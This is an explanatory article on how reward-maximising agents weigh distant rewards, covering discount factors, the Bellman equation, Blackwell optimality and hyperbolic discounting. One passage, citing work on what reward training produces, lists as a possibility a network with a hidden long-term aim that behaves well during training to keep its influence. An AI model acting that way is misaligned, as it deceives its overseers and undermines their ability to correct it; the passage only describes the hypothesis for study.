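# How far ahead reward-maximising agents plan: discounting, tools and memory

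## Discounted reward and the different meanings of "horizon"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward, a number it receives after an action. Researchers call the program the agent and everything it acts on the environment. Rewards often come late. A chess program, for example, may get its only reward when the game ends, after some forty moves. Almost any such problem therefore needs a rule for weighing late rewards against early ones. Researchers usually use a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for every step of delay. With γ below 1, rewards far enough off have almost no influence on what the agent does. The delay beyond which this happens is called the agent's "horizon", but the word is also used for several other things.

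In a simple example, a robot stands at a fork in a corridor. A socket one step to the left gives a reward of 1, and another five steps to the right gives a reward of 3. The run ends when the robot reaches either socket. The robot's position is the state, "left" and "right" are the actions, and a complete run is an episode. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The robot has no choices left after the fork, so only two policies matter here.

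To compare them the robot needs the return, the sum of the rewards from now on, each weighted by its discount. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard formula:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

A reward on the next step counts in full, and a reward on the fifth step is multiplied by γ⁴. With γ = 0.9, the right-hand socket is worth 3 × 0.656, or about 1.97, so the robot should go right. With γ = 0.7, the same socket is worth about 0.72, less than the 1 on the left, so the robot should go left. The best choice changes at γ ≈ 0.76, although the corridor, the rewards and the robot's knowledge of both stay the same.

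The value function gives the expected return from a state, or from an action in a state, under a given policy. This return is an average because chance can affect the outcome, for instance if the robot's wheels sometimes slip. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) stresses that a state can be valuable because of where it leads, even if it gives little reward itself. The first cell to the right of the fork gives no reward, yet at γ = 0.9 its value is 2.19. A robot with correct values for its two actions can choose well by comparing them, without working through the corridor cell by cell.

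In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) describe an agent that crosses a grid with six exits at increasing distances. The second and sixth exits both give an average reward of 35, but the second is four moves away and the sixth is twelve. If γ = 0.8 and the agent maximises average discounted reward, the second exit is worth 17.9 and the sixth 3.0. The fifth exit has the highest average reward, 45, but is worth only 6.0 because it is ten moves away.

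### Why discount at all

One reason to discount rewards is that some tasks have no natural end. *From Classical to Quantum Reinforcement Learning and Its Applications in Quantum Control* (2026) gives the example of a controller that keeps an industrial plant at the right temperature. Without a discount, a policy that earns 1 per step forever and a policy that earns 2 per step forever both have an infinite total, so we can't use the totals to compare them. With γ = 0.9, the totals are 10 and 20. Discounting also guarantees that the standard method of computing values, which starts from a guess and repeatedly improves it, settles on a single answer.

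Setting a fixed deadline or maximising average reward per step also gives a finite number. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) discusses the average-reward approach at length. Its drawback is that, over an endless run, the average gives no weight to reward earned in a temporary early phase.

The discount can also describe a real feature of the agent or its world. In economics it represents time preference, a person's willingness to trade later consumption for earlier. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, traces this reading to Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1960 derived a constant discount factor from the assumptions that people prefer earlier rewards to otherwise equal later ones and that their preferences depend on relative delays, not calendar dates. The discount can also represent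 the risk that the process ends. If that chance is 1 − γ at each step, maximising the undiscounted total reward is the same as maximising the discounted one. Dewanto and Gallagher add that the chance must not depend on what the agent does, so the formula does not fit a robot that wears out its own engine by driving hard.

The last reason to discount is to reduce noise. A learning agent estimates returns from sampled episodes, and each later reward in the sum adds randomness. *Processing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) offers the intuition that a discount acts like an extra chance of the process restarting at every step, which makes each sample shorter. This makes the estimates steadier but also biased, because they give later rewards less weight than the designer may have wanted.

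Dewanto and Gallagher call a discount inherent when it belongs to the problem and artificial when the designer adds it to simplify the mathematics or help the learning. This distinction affects how we interpret a short horizon. An investor who discounts at the interest rate is pursuing the right goal, but a warehouse robot with γ = 0.99, whose owner cares equally about every hour of the year, is short-sighted because of its training method. Rawat notes that reinforcement learning researchers often treat γ as a tuning parameter, whereas an economist would treat it as a claim about preferences.

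### Five quantities under one name

The *discount horizon* is 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is ten steps at γ = 0.9. It measures how much the agent values later rewards. An agent can predict a reward well beyond this horizon and still give it little weight.

*Look-ahead depth* is how many steps into the future the agent computes or represents before it acts. A club chess player who works out three moves and then judges the position by eye has a look-ahead depth of three. Computation limits this depth. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes planning, where the agent already has a true description of its environment and the difficulty lies in the calculation, from reinforcement learning, where it must first find out what the environment is like. Even when the agent knows the rules, full calculation is often infeasible. Rawat recounts Claude Shannon's 1950 estimate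 that chess, with about thirty legal moves per position, allows some 10¹²⁰ continuations. Shannon's remedy was to search to a fixed depth and score the positions reached there with an evaluation function, which plays the role of a value function. If those scores already reflect what tends to happen forty moves later, a three-move search can serve a distant goal.

*Credit assignment length* is how many steps pass before the better action shows a higher total reward than the others. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) defines it for each decision as the smallest n at which a best action has a strictly higher sum of discounted rewards over the next n steps than every action that is not best. The length for a whole task is the largest such n along the way, under the optimal policy that keeps this maximum smallest. At the fork, with γ = 0.9, the length is five,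 because "left" leads by 1 to 0 for four steps and "right" overtakes it on the fifth. With γ = 0.7, the best action is "left" and the length drops to one. The discount can therefore change the credit assignment length, but the discount horizon is a different quantity that depends on γ alone.

*Memory length* is how far back in its observations an agent must look to act well now. A driver who parked on level four in the morning needs to remember that at six in the evening, but needs hardly anything from the hours between. Ni and colleagues define a policy's memory length as the smallest number of recent observations and actions it needs to make the same choices as it would with its full history.

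The *task-completion time horizon* is used in testing language-model agents, programs in which a language model takes many actions in a row. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, often 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Because the unit is human working time, the horizon doesn't directly count the model's own steps or imply a discount factor. It also depends on the software around the model. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *The Horizon Gap* that the same model finishes longer tasks when that software is better.

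Chen and colleagues criticise writers on such agents for confusing three further notions: the number of steps a task requires, how much text a model can take in at once, and the persistence of information across steps or sessions. Textbooks use "horizon" in yet another sense, where a "finite-horizon" problem is simply one that stops after a fixed number of steps.

An agent can be long on one of the five and short on another. Two lines are enough to show it:

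- Agent A has γ = 0.999 and searches two moves ahead, with no value function. A reward 500 steps away keeps about 61% of its weight, and the agent never finds it.
- Agent B has γ = 0.5 and a perfect simulator a thousand moves deep. It computes every distant reward, and one that is ten steps away keeps a thousandth of its weight.

Giving agent A a deeper search would change its behaviour a good deal. Giving one to agent B would change almost nothing.

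Two mazes built by Ni and colleagues show that memory length and credit assignment length can also vary independently. In the Passive T-Maze, the agent learns at the start which of two goals holds the reward, then walks down a long corridor and must turn towards the right one. It has to remember the first observation for the whole episode. Yet credit assignment takes only one step, because any delay in the corridor brings an immediate small penalty and the correct turn brings an immediate reward. The Active T-Maze moves the clue one cell to the left of the starting point, so the agent must first step away from the corridor to read it. That step brings no advantage until the final reward, so the credit assignment length rises from one step to the full length of the episode. A test called Umbrella Length has the reverse combination to the Passive T-Maze. By their estimate, the agent needs only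 its latest observation, while credit assignment spans the whole task.

### Two senses of "reward-maximising"

The phrase "reward-maximising agent" can mean an *explicit maximiser*, a procedure that takes a stated reward and discount γ and computes the policy with the highest return. One example is value iteration, which passes the value of rewarding states back step by step to the states that lead to them. Another is AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly. For an explicit maximiser, γ is part of the goal, so changing γ changes what the agent pursues.

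The phrase can also mean a *reward-trained network*, a neural network whose weights training has adjusted, over many episodes, towards behaviour that earned reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that such a network generally does not become an agent in the first sense. Writing about policy-gradient methods, which make actions more likely when good returns follow them, he describes reward as a signal that strengthens whatever computations produced the behaviour. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its habits of spotting and grabbing rubbish, but need not make it care about the reward itself.

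Training selects for high reward, but Turner argues that this need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies it. If the goal in every training episode is also the only red object in view, a network that heads for red objects does as well as one that heads for the goal. More generally, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) states that when a network carries out some search or planning of its own, its internal objective is not guaranteed to match the training objective, because the two only have to agree on the training data.

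This argument does not rule out reward-seeking, and Turner accepts that it could happen. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes several kinds of network that could score equally well in training: one that seeks reward, one that has some long-term aim and behaves well to keep its influence, and one that is a collection of narrow habits. Which of them appears depends on other factors, such as what the network learned before reward training began.

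Training with γ = 0.99 makes some behaviours more likely than others. In experiments with small transformers, *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) found that the training discount affects which textbook decision rule the network's choices resemble. But the trained network need not have a preference for discounting at 0.99. In a situation unlike its training, it might trade present against future at some other rate, or at no consistent rate. The long-term aim in the list above, if training ever produced it, could extend well past the discount horizon used in training.

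Different kinds of evidence therefore bear on different claims. Derivations from the Bellman equation, which defines a state's value through the values of the states that follow it, apply to explicit maximisers, as do calculations of what a tool or a notebook adds. Small agents that learn action values come close to being explicit maximisers, since they pick the action with the highest estimated discounted return, and γ enters into every choice even if the estimates are poor. Policy-gradient agents, including most language models trained with rewards, are reward-trained networks. Varying γ in their training shows what that training produces, not what the agents prefer. Choice tests, which offer a smaller reward soon against a larger one later, test preference directly in people, pigeons and language models, without assuming how the chooser acquired it. Measurements of look-ahead and task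 length are evidence of ability, and a model could do very well on both with any discount factor or none.

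## What the Bellman recursion implies for a discount factor below one

The effect of γ on distant rewards follows from an equation that Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s. It rests on his principle of optimality, which Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, summarise as the observation that optimal solutions consist of optimal parts. If the best route from A to C passes through B, then its second half is also the best route from B to C. We can therefore write the value of a state in terms of the values one step later:

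V\*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V\*(s′) ]

This is the Bellman optimality equation. V\*(s) is the highest expected return available from state s, r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a there, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum over all possible next states is the average value of the state the agent reaches. The equation assumes that the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. Where it doesn't, *AIXIJS* (Leike and Aslanides, 2016) replaces the state with the agent's whole history, and the recursion keeps the same form.

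### Where the powers of γ come from

The equation contains γ only once, but applying it repeatedly produces powers of γ. In the corridor example again, with γ = 0.9, the cell next to the right-hand socket is worth 3, because the robot collects the reward in one step. The cell before it is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and the next two back are worth 2.43 and 2.19. The fork is one cell further back, so its value has been multiplied by 0.9 four times, which gives 0.9⁴ × 3 ≈ 1.97.

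The general case works the same way. Write r₀ for the reward that follows the current action, r₁ for the next one, and so on, and E for the expected value. Substituting the equation into itself gives

V\*(s₀) = max E[ r₀ + γV\*(s₁) ]

= max E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²V\*(s₂) ]

= max E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³V\*(s₃) ]

and so on. The maximum now covers all the choices made so far, each of which may depend on what has happened up to that point. After H rounds the first H rewards stand on their own, and everything later sits in a single term, γᴴ times the value of the state the agent has reached by then. A reward at delay t has weight γᵗ, where the reward for the current action has delay 0.

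Delay here is measured in decisions. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that the discount factor is part of the objective, not the physical sampling interval. A robot with γ = 0.99 that chooses an action ten times a second has a discount horizon of ten seconds. If it chooses once a second with the same γ, the horizon is 100 seconds.

### Contraction and truncation

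To compute values, we can start from any guess V, put it into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation and get a new guess, TV. This works because the operation T shrinks differences. Take a second guess W that differs from V by at most D in any state. For a given state and action, the immediate reward is the same in both calculations and cancels. What remains is γ times an average of differences no larger than D, so the two results differ by at most γD. That holds for every action, and if two lists differ by at most γD entry by entry, their largest entries differ by at most γD too. So

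largest gap between TV and TW ≤ γ × largest gap between V and W.

Mathematicians call such an operation a contraction. The equation can have only one solution, because T would have to leave two solutions unchanged while also bringing them closer together, which is impossible. Applying T repeatedly converges to that solution from any starting guess, and each round multiplies the error by at most γ. Reducing the error to 1% of its initial size takes at most 459 rounds at γ = 0.99 and at most 4,603 at γ = 0.999.

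*Deep Reinforcement Learning* states this guarantee for bounded rewards and a γ below 1. With γ = 1, the inequality still holds, but the gap no longer has to shrink. A task with a deadline can still use γ = 1 because the deadline ends the recursion, but a state's value then depends on how much time is left.

The same factor limits what an agent loses by ignoring the distant future. Suppose no reward is larger than Rmax in size. All the rewards from delay H onward then add up to at most

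γᴴ·Rmax + γᴴ⁺¹·Rmax + γᴴ⁺²·Rmax + … = γᴴ·Rmax/(1 − γ).

If no reward exceeds Rmax in absolute value, dropping all rewards after the first n steps changes the value of any policy, and therefore the highest achievable value, by at most γⁿRmax/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and Rmax = 1, no value can exceed 100, and the rewards after the first 299 steps contribute at most 4.95. To guarantee that the omitted part is below 0.01, we have to count the first 917 steps.

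When two policies are compared over their first H steps, the estimate can be too high for one and too low for the other, so later rewards could reverse their order unless one leads by more than twice the bound. The bound also holds only if the size of the rewards is limited. If rewards grow by 2% per step and the discount is only 1% per step, the return is infinite.

### Three ways to measure the horizon

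An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is called the discount horizon. The discounted agent values this endless stream as much as an undiscounted agent would value 1/(1 − γ) rewards of 1.

*On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) describes a world that sends the agent back to the start with probability 1 − γ after every step. A run between two resets lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, the same number as before, and the long-run average reward per step is exactly 1 − γ times the discounted return. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore ranks policies as if it were maximising average reward in a world that restarts every 100 steps on average.

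A reward at the discount horizon keeps about 37% of its weight. The exact figure is 34.9% at γ = 0.9 and 36.6% at γ = 0.99, and it approaches 1/e, or 36.8%, as γ approaches 1. The half-life, the delay at which the weight has halved, is ln 2/ln(1/γ), or about 0.69 of the discount horizon when γ is near 1.

Leike uses the ε-effective horizon, the number of steps after which at most a share ε of the total discount weight remains. The weight left after H steps is γᴴ/(1 − γ), which is a share γᴴ of the total, 1/(1 − γ). The ε-effective horizon is therefore the smallest whole number H for which γᴴ ≤ ε. It stays the same throughout the agent's life under exponential discounting but changes under some other discount functions.

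| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount horizon (steps) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Half-life (steps) | 6.6 | 69 | 693 |
| ε-effective horizon, ε = 5% | 29 | 299 | 2,995 |
| ε-effective horizon, ε = 1% | 44 | 459 | 4,603 |
| Longest delay at which 10 beats 1 now | 21 | 229 | 2,301 |
| Longest delay at which 1,000 beats 1 now | 65 | 687 | 6,904 |

Aslanides describes the ε-effective horizon as how far an agent can plan ahead while still accounting for a proportion 1 − ε of the available return. This description is accurate when rewards arrive evenly. But if the only reward comes after 400 steps, an agent with γ = 0.99 that ignores everything beyond step 299 misses the entire return.

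### Why the horizon is not a cutoff

The last two rows of the table compare a reward of 1 now with a reward of R after d steps. The later reward is worth more when γᵈ·R exceeds 1, which means d is less than ln R/ln(1/γ). At γ = 0.99, the agent should wait up to 229 steps for a reward of 10 and up to 687 steps for a reward of 1,000, although the discount horizon is 100 steps.

But the delay a reward can justify grows only with the logarithm of its size. Each further factor of ten adds about 229 steps. A reward would have to be about 4 × 10⁴³ times as large as the one available now to be worth waiting 10,000 steps for. In a task whose rewards differ by at most a factor of a thousand, a single reward more than 687 steps away can't outweigh even the smallest one available immediately. It can still decide between options that are otherwise nearly equal, and many such rewards together can outweigh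 a single early one.

An agent can also pass up a goal that lies well inside its discount horizon. Georgiev and colleagues put a robot in a row of six cells numbered 0 to 5, with the goal at cell 5. A move from cell x carries a penalty of x + 1, so the trip from cell 0 carries a total penalty of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, and there are no penalties after the robot arrives. The robot can also push against the wall at cell 0 forever, with a penalty of 1 per step. Without discounting, the total penalty for pushing is infinite. With γ = 0.9, it is 10, compared with 11.4 for the trip, so the optimal policy never reaches the goal, even though the goal is five steps away and the discount horizon is ten. The robot sets off only if γ is above about 0.916. This is because the penalties for travelling come early, while the saving from having arrived is spread over an endless future that discounting reduces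 to the equivalent of a few steps.

### The best choice can switch back

When an agent chooses between one early and one late reward, raising γ can move it from the early reward to the late one, but not back again. With more than two rewards, the agent can switch to a different choice and then switch back as γ rises.

Suppose option A pays 1 now and 10 at delay 20, and option B pays 4 at delay 5.

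| γ | A: 1 + 10γ²⁰ | B: 4γ⁵ | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.13 | A |
| 0.9 | 2.22 | 2.36 | B |
| 0.99 | 9.18 | 3.80 | A |

Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 now and 10 after 20 steps, while action B gives 4 after 5 steps. At γ = 0.5 the agent chooses A for the immediate reward, since the 10 adds only about a hundred-thousandth to A's value. At γ = 0.9 it chooses B, because the 4 is discounted much less. At γ = 0.99 it chooses A again, now because of the 10. The agent's choice switches from A to B at γ ≈ 0.765 and back to A at γ ≈ 0.909.

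The differences between the two reward streams limit how many times the preference can switch as γ varies. A minus B is +1 at delay 0, −4 at delay 5 and +10 at delay 20, so the difference in value is 1 − 4γ⁵ + 10γ²⁰. The coefficients change sign twice, so by Descartes' rule of signs this difference is zero for at most two positive values of γ. When a single early reward is compared with a single late one, the sign changes once, so the preference can switch at most once.

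Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) show in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that, even with only two policies, the optimal one can change any number of times as γ varies. In their construction, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while the other leads through a chain of states with a reward at each. The value of the second action is a polynomial in γ, and they can choose the rewards so that it crosses 1 at whatever values of γ they like. With six states, for example, the best action changes at γ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

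A policy that is best at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.95 may not be best at 0.99, or even at 0.93. Behaviour that looks far-sighted at one discount factor may also come from an early reward that happens to lie on the same path, as with option A at γ = 0.5.

### Blackwell optimality

If a problem has finitely many states and actions, an agent eventually has no reason to switch policies as γ rises towards 1. The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every such problem has a policy that is optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal.

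The proof, as Grand-Clément and Petrik present it, starts from the Bellman equation for a fixed policy. With no maximum to take, this is a system of ordinary linear equations, one per state:

V(s) = r(s) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s) · V(s′)

Solving the Bellman recursion for a fixed policy gives each state's value as a ratio of polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is then also a ratio of polynomials, so it is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many points. A finite problem has finitely many policies that assign a fixed action to each state, and one of these is always optimal. So there are only finitely many values of γ at which any two of these policies change order. Above the largest of these values, which is below 1, the order stays the same.

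The argument does not hold without finiteness. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) constructs a robust decision problem, in which the agent must prepare for the worst case among infinitely many possible transition probabilities. In this problem, the values of two actions cross infinitely often as γ approaches 1, so no policy is Blackwell optimal.

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest threshold above which every optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. It is about 0.909 in the example with options A and B, and about 0.916 for the robot at the wall. They distinguish it from the threshold above which a particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. Earlier work, including Dewanto and Gallagher's, had treated the two as the same. One of their examples has three actions worth 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The first action is optimal for every γ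 from 0.5 upward. But the Blackwell discount factor is 0.75, because at that value the third action is also worth 1, and an algorithm that solves the problem there may return it even though it is not Blackwell optimal.

The threshold can be extremely close to 1, if only because two rewards can be almost equal. If an agent chooses between 1 now and 1.000001 one step later, it takes the larger reward only if γ is above about 0.999999. A smaller difference raises the threshold further, so no general bound below 1 is possible unless we limit how finely rewards and probabilities can differ.

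*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) does this by assuming that rewards are whole numbers of size at most W and that transition probabilities are multiples of 1/M. Even then, chance can make the threshold very high. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can wait at the start for zero reward or accept a negative reward to attempt a chain of transitions. Each transition succeeds with probability 1/M, and any failure sends the agent back to the start. If the agent reaches the end of the chain, it receives a reward of 1 per step forever.

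Suppose each attempt reduces the agent's reward by 1, M = 10, and there are seven states, so the agent needs six successes in a row. An attempt then has a one in a million chance of succeeding. Success earns the agent 1 per step forever, which is worth roughly 1/(1 − γ) after discounting, so an attempt is worthwhile only if the discount horizon is longer than about a million steps. An agent with γ = 0.9999 therefore never tries, even though it would eventually succeed if it kept trying. Each additional state multiplies the required horizon by ten.

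Allamigeon and colleagues also show that, with n states, the discount horizon needed for Blackwell optimality is at most about 4W·Mⁿ⁻¹ times the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 objects. For seven states with W = 1 and M = 10, this comes to about 280 million steps. The earlier bound by Grand-Clément and Petrik gives a number with 275 digits for a problem of this size. The factor Mⁿ⁻¹ also appears in the chain example, so that part of the new bound can't be improved. Even in some problems without randomness, the necessary horizon grows faster than any fixed power of the number of states, though how much faster is an open question.

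These are worst cases, and many problems have thresholds as low as 0.91. But a designer who doesn't know the environment in detail can't tell which kind of problem the agent faces.

### The objection that discounting is the wrong objective

If a designer cares equally about all of an agent's future, a γ below 1 is at best a convenience. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue that it is worse than a convenience for a large class of tasks. These are continuing tasks, which have no natural end, in which the agent uses function approximation (a neural network or some other compact formula) because there are too many states to list.

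Under discounting, a policy is optimal if its value in every state is at least as high as that of any other policy. Such a policy always exists when the agent can store a separate action for each state. A compact formula, such as a neural network, can represent only some policies, and usually the optimal one isn't among them. Suppose a cleaning robot's network can't tell two rooms apart, and the best move is left in one and right in the other. Always going left has the higher value in the first room, and always going right does in the second. Neither policy is better in both rooms, so by this definition neither is best.

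To rank the two we need a single number for each policy, which means deciding how much weight each state gets. Naik and colleagues consider using the value at the starting state, but a continuing task may never return there. They find it more natural to weight each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run. If we do that, the discount drops out. When we draw the first state from the long-run distribution, every later state has the same distribution, so the expected reward is the policy's average reward r̄ at every step. The weighted value is then

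r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄/(1 − γ),

and since 1/(1 − γ) is the same for all policies, the ranking is by average reward whatever γ is.

However, ordinary algorithms don't optimise this weighted value. Q-learning, for example, picks the action with the highest estimated discounted return, and γ affects which action that is. Naik and colleagues give an example with one recurring choice: going left gives a reward of 1 immediately, and going right gives a reward of 2 after five steps. If both routes take five steps to return to the choice, left averages 0.2 per step and right averages 0.4, but an agent with γ below 0.84 goes left every time.

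They propose maximising average reward directly. This measure gives every policy a single number, so there is a best policy among those the network can represent. They argue that raising γ towards 1 is no substitute, because how high γ must be depends on details of the environment that the agent doesn't know beforehand, and because most algorithms that learn discounted values become less stable as γ rises.

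Average reward ignores early rewards, so it can't separate two policies that end up in the same routine, even if one of them loses a lot of reward on the way. Blackwell optimality does separate them, since the early loss still counts for any γ below 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik add that a tiny change in a policy can make its average reward jump, which is a problem for methods that improve a policy by small adjustments. The Bellman operation for average reward also isn't a contraction, and the corresponding equation can have several solutions. Most recent algorithms avoid these problems by making assumptions about the environment, but some of the usual ones are computationally intractable to check even with a complete description of it.

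An agent that maximises average reward can also fail to reach its goal. Georgiev and colleagues are as critical of discounting as Naik and colleagues are, and call it a heuristic with little meaning in engineering. But when they make a task with a goal endless, by sending the robot back to the start each time it arrives, they find that it may circle forever in a region where moving incurs little penalty. A bonus for reaching the goal can prevent this, but if the bonus is too large, the robot may take a shorter route with a higher total penalty to collect it more often. Where a task has a real end, they recommend letting the robot stop there and adding up its actual penalties without a discount.

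The main defence of discounting is that it can still maximise average reward. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that, in every finite problem, any policy that is optimal for a γ above the Blackwell discount factor also maximises average reward. The high γ isn't a serious obstacle in theory if a complete description of the problem is available. They show that linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, then finds the policy in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the description.

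This answers the objection for planning, where the agent has that description and can store an action for every state, but not for an agent that has to learn with a neural network, which is the case Naik and colleagues have in mind. Such an agent can't compute the threshold, and learning is harder with long horizons. Allamigeon and colleagues cite learning methods whose complexity grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ). Going from a discount horizon of 100 steps to the million steps of the chain example would multiply that complexity by about a trillion.

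The objection has much less force when the discount is inherent in the problem. An investor who discounts at the interest rate would be wrong to maximise the long-run average instead. When the discount is artificial and the task is endless, discounted return from the start is still a well-defined objective, but maximising it is equivalent to maximising the average reward of a task that resets at random. If the real task never resets, the agent will neglect actions whose rewards arrive much more than 1/(1 − γ) steps later, unless those rewards are large enough to make up for the delay.

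## Exponential and hyperbolic discounting compared

Exponential discounting multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor γ at every step of delay, whereas hyperbolic discounting gives a reward at delay t the weight 1/(1 + kt), where the positive number k sets how fast the weight falls at first. With k = 1 per day, a one-day wait halves the weight of a reward available now, but extending a ten-day wait to eleven days removes only a twelfth of the remaining weight. This curve often fits the choices of people and animals better than an exponential does. It also keeps some weight on rewards so distant that an exponential gives them practically none. However, an agent that discounts hyperbolically may abandon its own plans.

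### Deriving both curves from risk

Both curves can describe the risk that a reward disappears before it arrives. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, give the example of a blackbird that waits for raspberries to ripen while a flock of crows may come and eat them first. The hazard rate λ is the chance per unit of time that the crows arrive, given that they haven't come yet. If λ is constant, the chance s(t) that the berries are still there at time t shrinks at the rate λs(t), so

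s(t) = e^(−λt) = γᵗ, with γ = e^(−λ).

A bird that wants the highest expected amount of fruit should multiply the value of the ripe berries by the probability of getting them. With a known, constant hazard of 0.05 per day, this probability falls exponentially with the delay, which gives exponential discounting with γ ≈ 0.951 per day.

Suppose the hazard is constant but the bird doesn't know whether γ is 0.9 or 0.99, which are equally likely. The chance of losing the berries on the first day is then 5.5%. But if they have lasted fifty days, the hazard is almost certainly the lower one, and the chance of losing them on the next day is 1.1%. The average of two exponentials therefore has a discount rate that falls with delay.

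Peter Sozou, an evolutionary theorist, showed in 1998 what kind of uncertainty produces an exact hyperbola. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, set out his derivation. Before the agent has any evidence, it gives each possible hazard λ the probability density (1/k)e^(−λ/k). This is an exponential prior with mean k, under which small hazards are more likely than large ones. Averaging the survival curves with these probabilities gives

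s(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

If the reward is still there at time t, high hazards have become less likely, so the agent's average estimate of the hazard has fallen from k to k/(1 + kt). This is the proportional rate at which the hyperbola declines at delay t. Other priors give other curves. For example, if every hazard between 0 and k is equally likely, the weight is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt).

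Each hazard corresponds to a discount factor, so we can also write the hyperbola as an average over discount factors. Substituting γ = e^(−λ) turns e^(−λt) into γᵗ and e^(−λ/k) into γ^(1/k), and dλ becomes dγ/γ once we reverse the limits of integration. The result is

1/(1 + kt) = ∫₀¹ w(γ)γᵗ dγ, with w(γ) = (1/k)γ^(1/k − 1).

With k = 1, w(γ) is 1 everywhere, so the hyperbola is the plain average of all exponentials with γ between 0 and 1. With k = 0.05, w(γ) is 20γ¹⁹, so 18% of the total weight is on values of γ above 0.99 and 2% is on values above 0.999. At long delays, exponentials with γ close to 1 make up nearly all of the average because the others are almost zero. Fedus and colleagues used this identity to build a learning agent that estimates values for several discount factors and combines them.

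### The long tail of the hyperbola

The two curves below start at the same discount rate, 0.05 per step.

| Delay (steps) | Hyperbola, k = 0.05 | Exponential, γ = e^(−0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.2% | 95.1% |
| 20 | 50% | 36.8% |
| 100 | 16.7% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | about 2 × 10⁻²⁰% |

The exponential halves every 14 steps. The hyperbola takes 20 steps to halve, another 40 to halve again and another 80 after that.

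The hyperbola falls so slowly that its weights have no finite sum. With k = 0.05, the first 100 weights add up to about 36, the first 1,000 to about 79 and the first 10,000 to about 125. All the exponential's weights add up to 20.5. Over an endless future, the hyperbola's remaining weight is infinite after any number of steps, so it has no finite ε-effective horizon.

A deadline restores a finite horizon for hyperbolic discounting, but the length of that horizon then depends mostly on the deadline. Hyperbolic discounting places 95% of its total weight on about the first 820 steps of a 1,000-step task and about the first 7,300 steps of a 10,000-step task. Exponential discounting places 95% of its weight on the first 60 steps in both.

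Without a deadline, an endless stream of reward can have infinite value under hyperbolic discounting, as it can without discounting. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) therefore either consider only environments whose rewards fade fast enough or replace the hyperbolic weight with 1/(1 + kt)^β for some β above 1, which has a finite sum. With k = 0.05, the ε-effective horizon for ε = 5% is about 370 steps when β = 2 and about 2 × 10¹⁴ steps when β = 1.1.

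The hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum because the agent allows for the hazard being almost zero. If the agent is sure that the hazard is at least 0.01, and has an exponential prior over the amount above 0.01, its discount curve is the hyperbola multiplied by e^(−0.01t). The weights then have a finite sum, and at long delays the curve falls at least as fast as an exponential with γ ≈ 0.99.

### How a preference reverses

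Suppose an agent with k = 1 per day can have either a reward of 10 on day ten or a reward of 15 on day eleven. The table shows how much the agent values each reward on different days.

| Day of evaluation | 10 on day ten | 15 on day eleven | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.25 | 15 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 15 |
| 8 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 15 |
| 9 | 5.00 | 5.00 | tie |
| 10 | 10.00 | 7.50 | 10 |

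For the first eight days the agent intends to wait for the reward of 15, but on day ten it takes the reward of 10, even though the rewards have not changed and it has learned nothing new. This is called time inconsistency, which means that a plan that was best when the agent made it stops being best merely because time has passed.

An exponential discounter can't reverse its preference this way. It compares 10 with 15γ on every day, because the wait that both rewards share multiplies both values by the same factor. It always chooses the 15 if γ is above two thirds and the 10 if γ is below it.

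### Which discounts keep plans consistent

Strotz (1955) proved in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that if a reward's weight depends only on its delay, exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces preference reversals. Ekeland and Lazrak (2008) give a short proof in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, based on how an agent trades off rewards at two dates.

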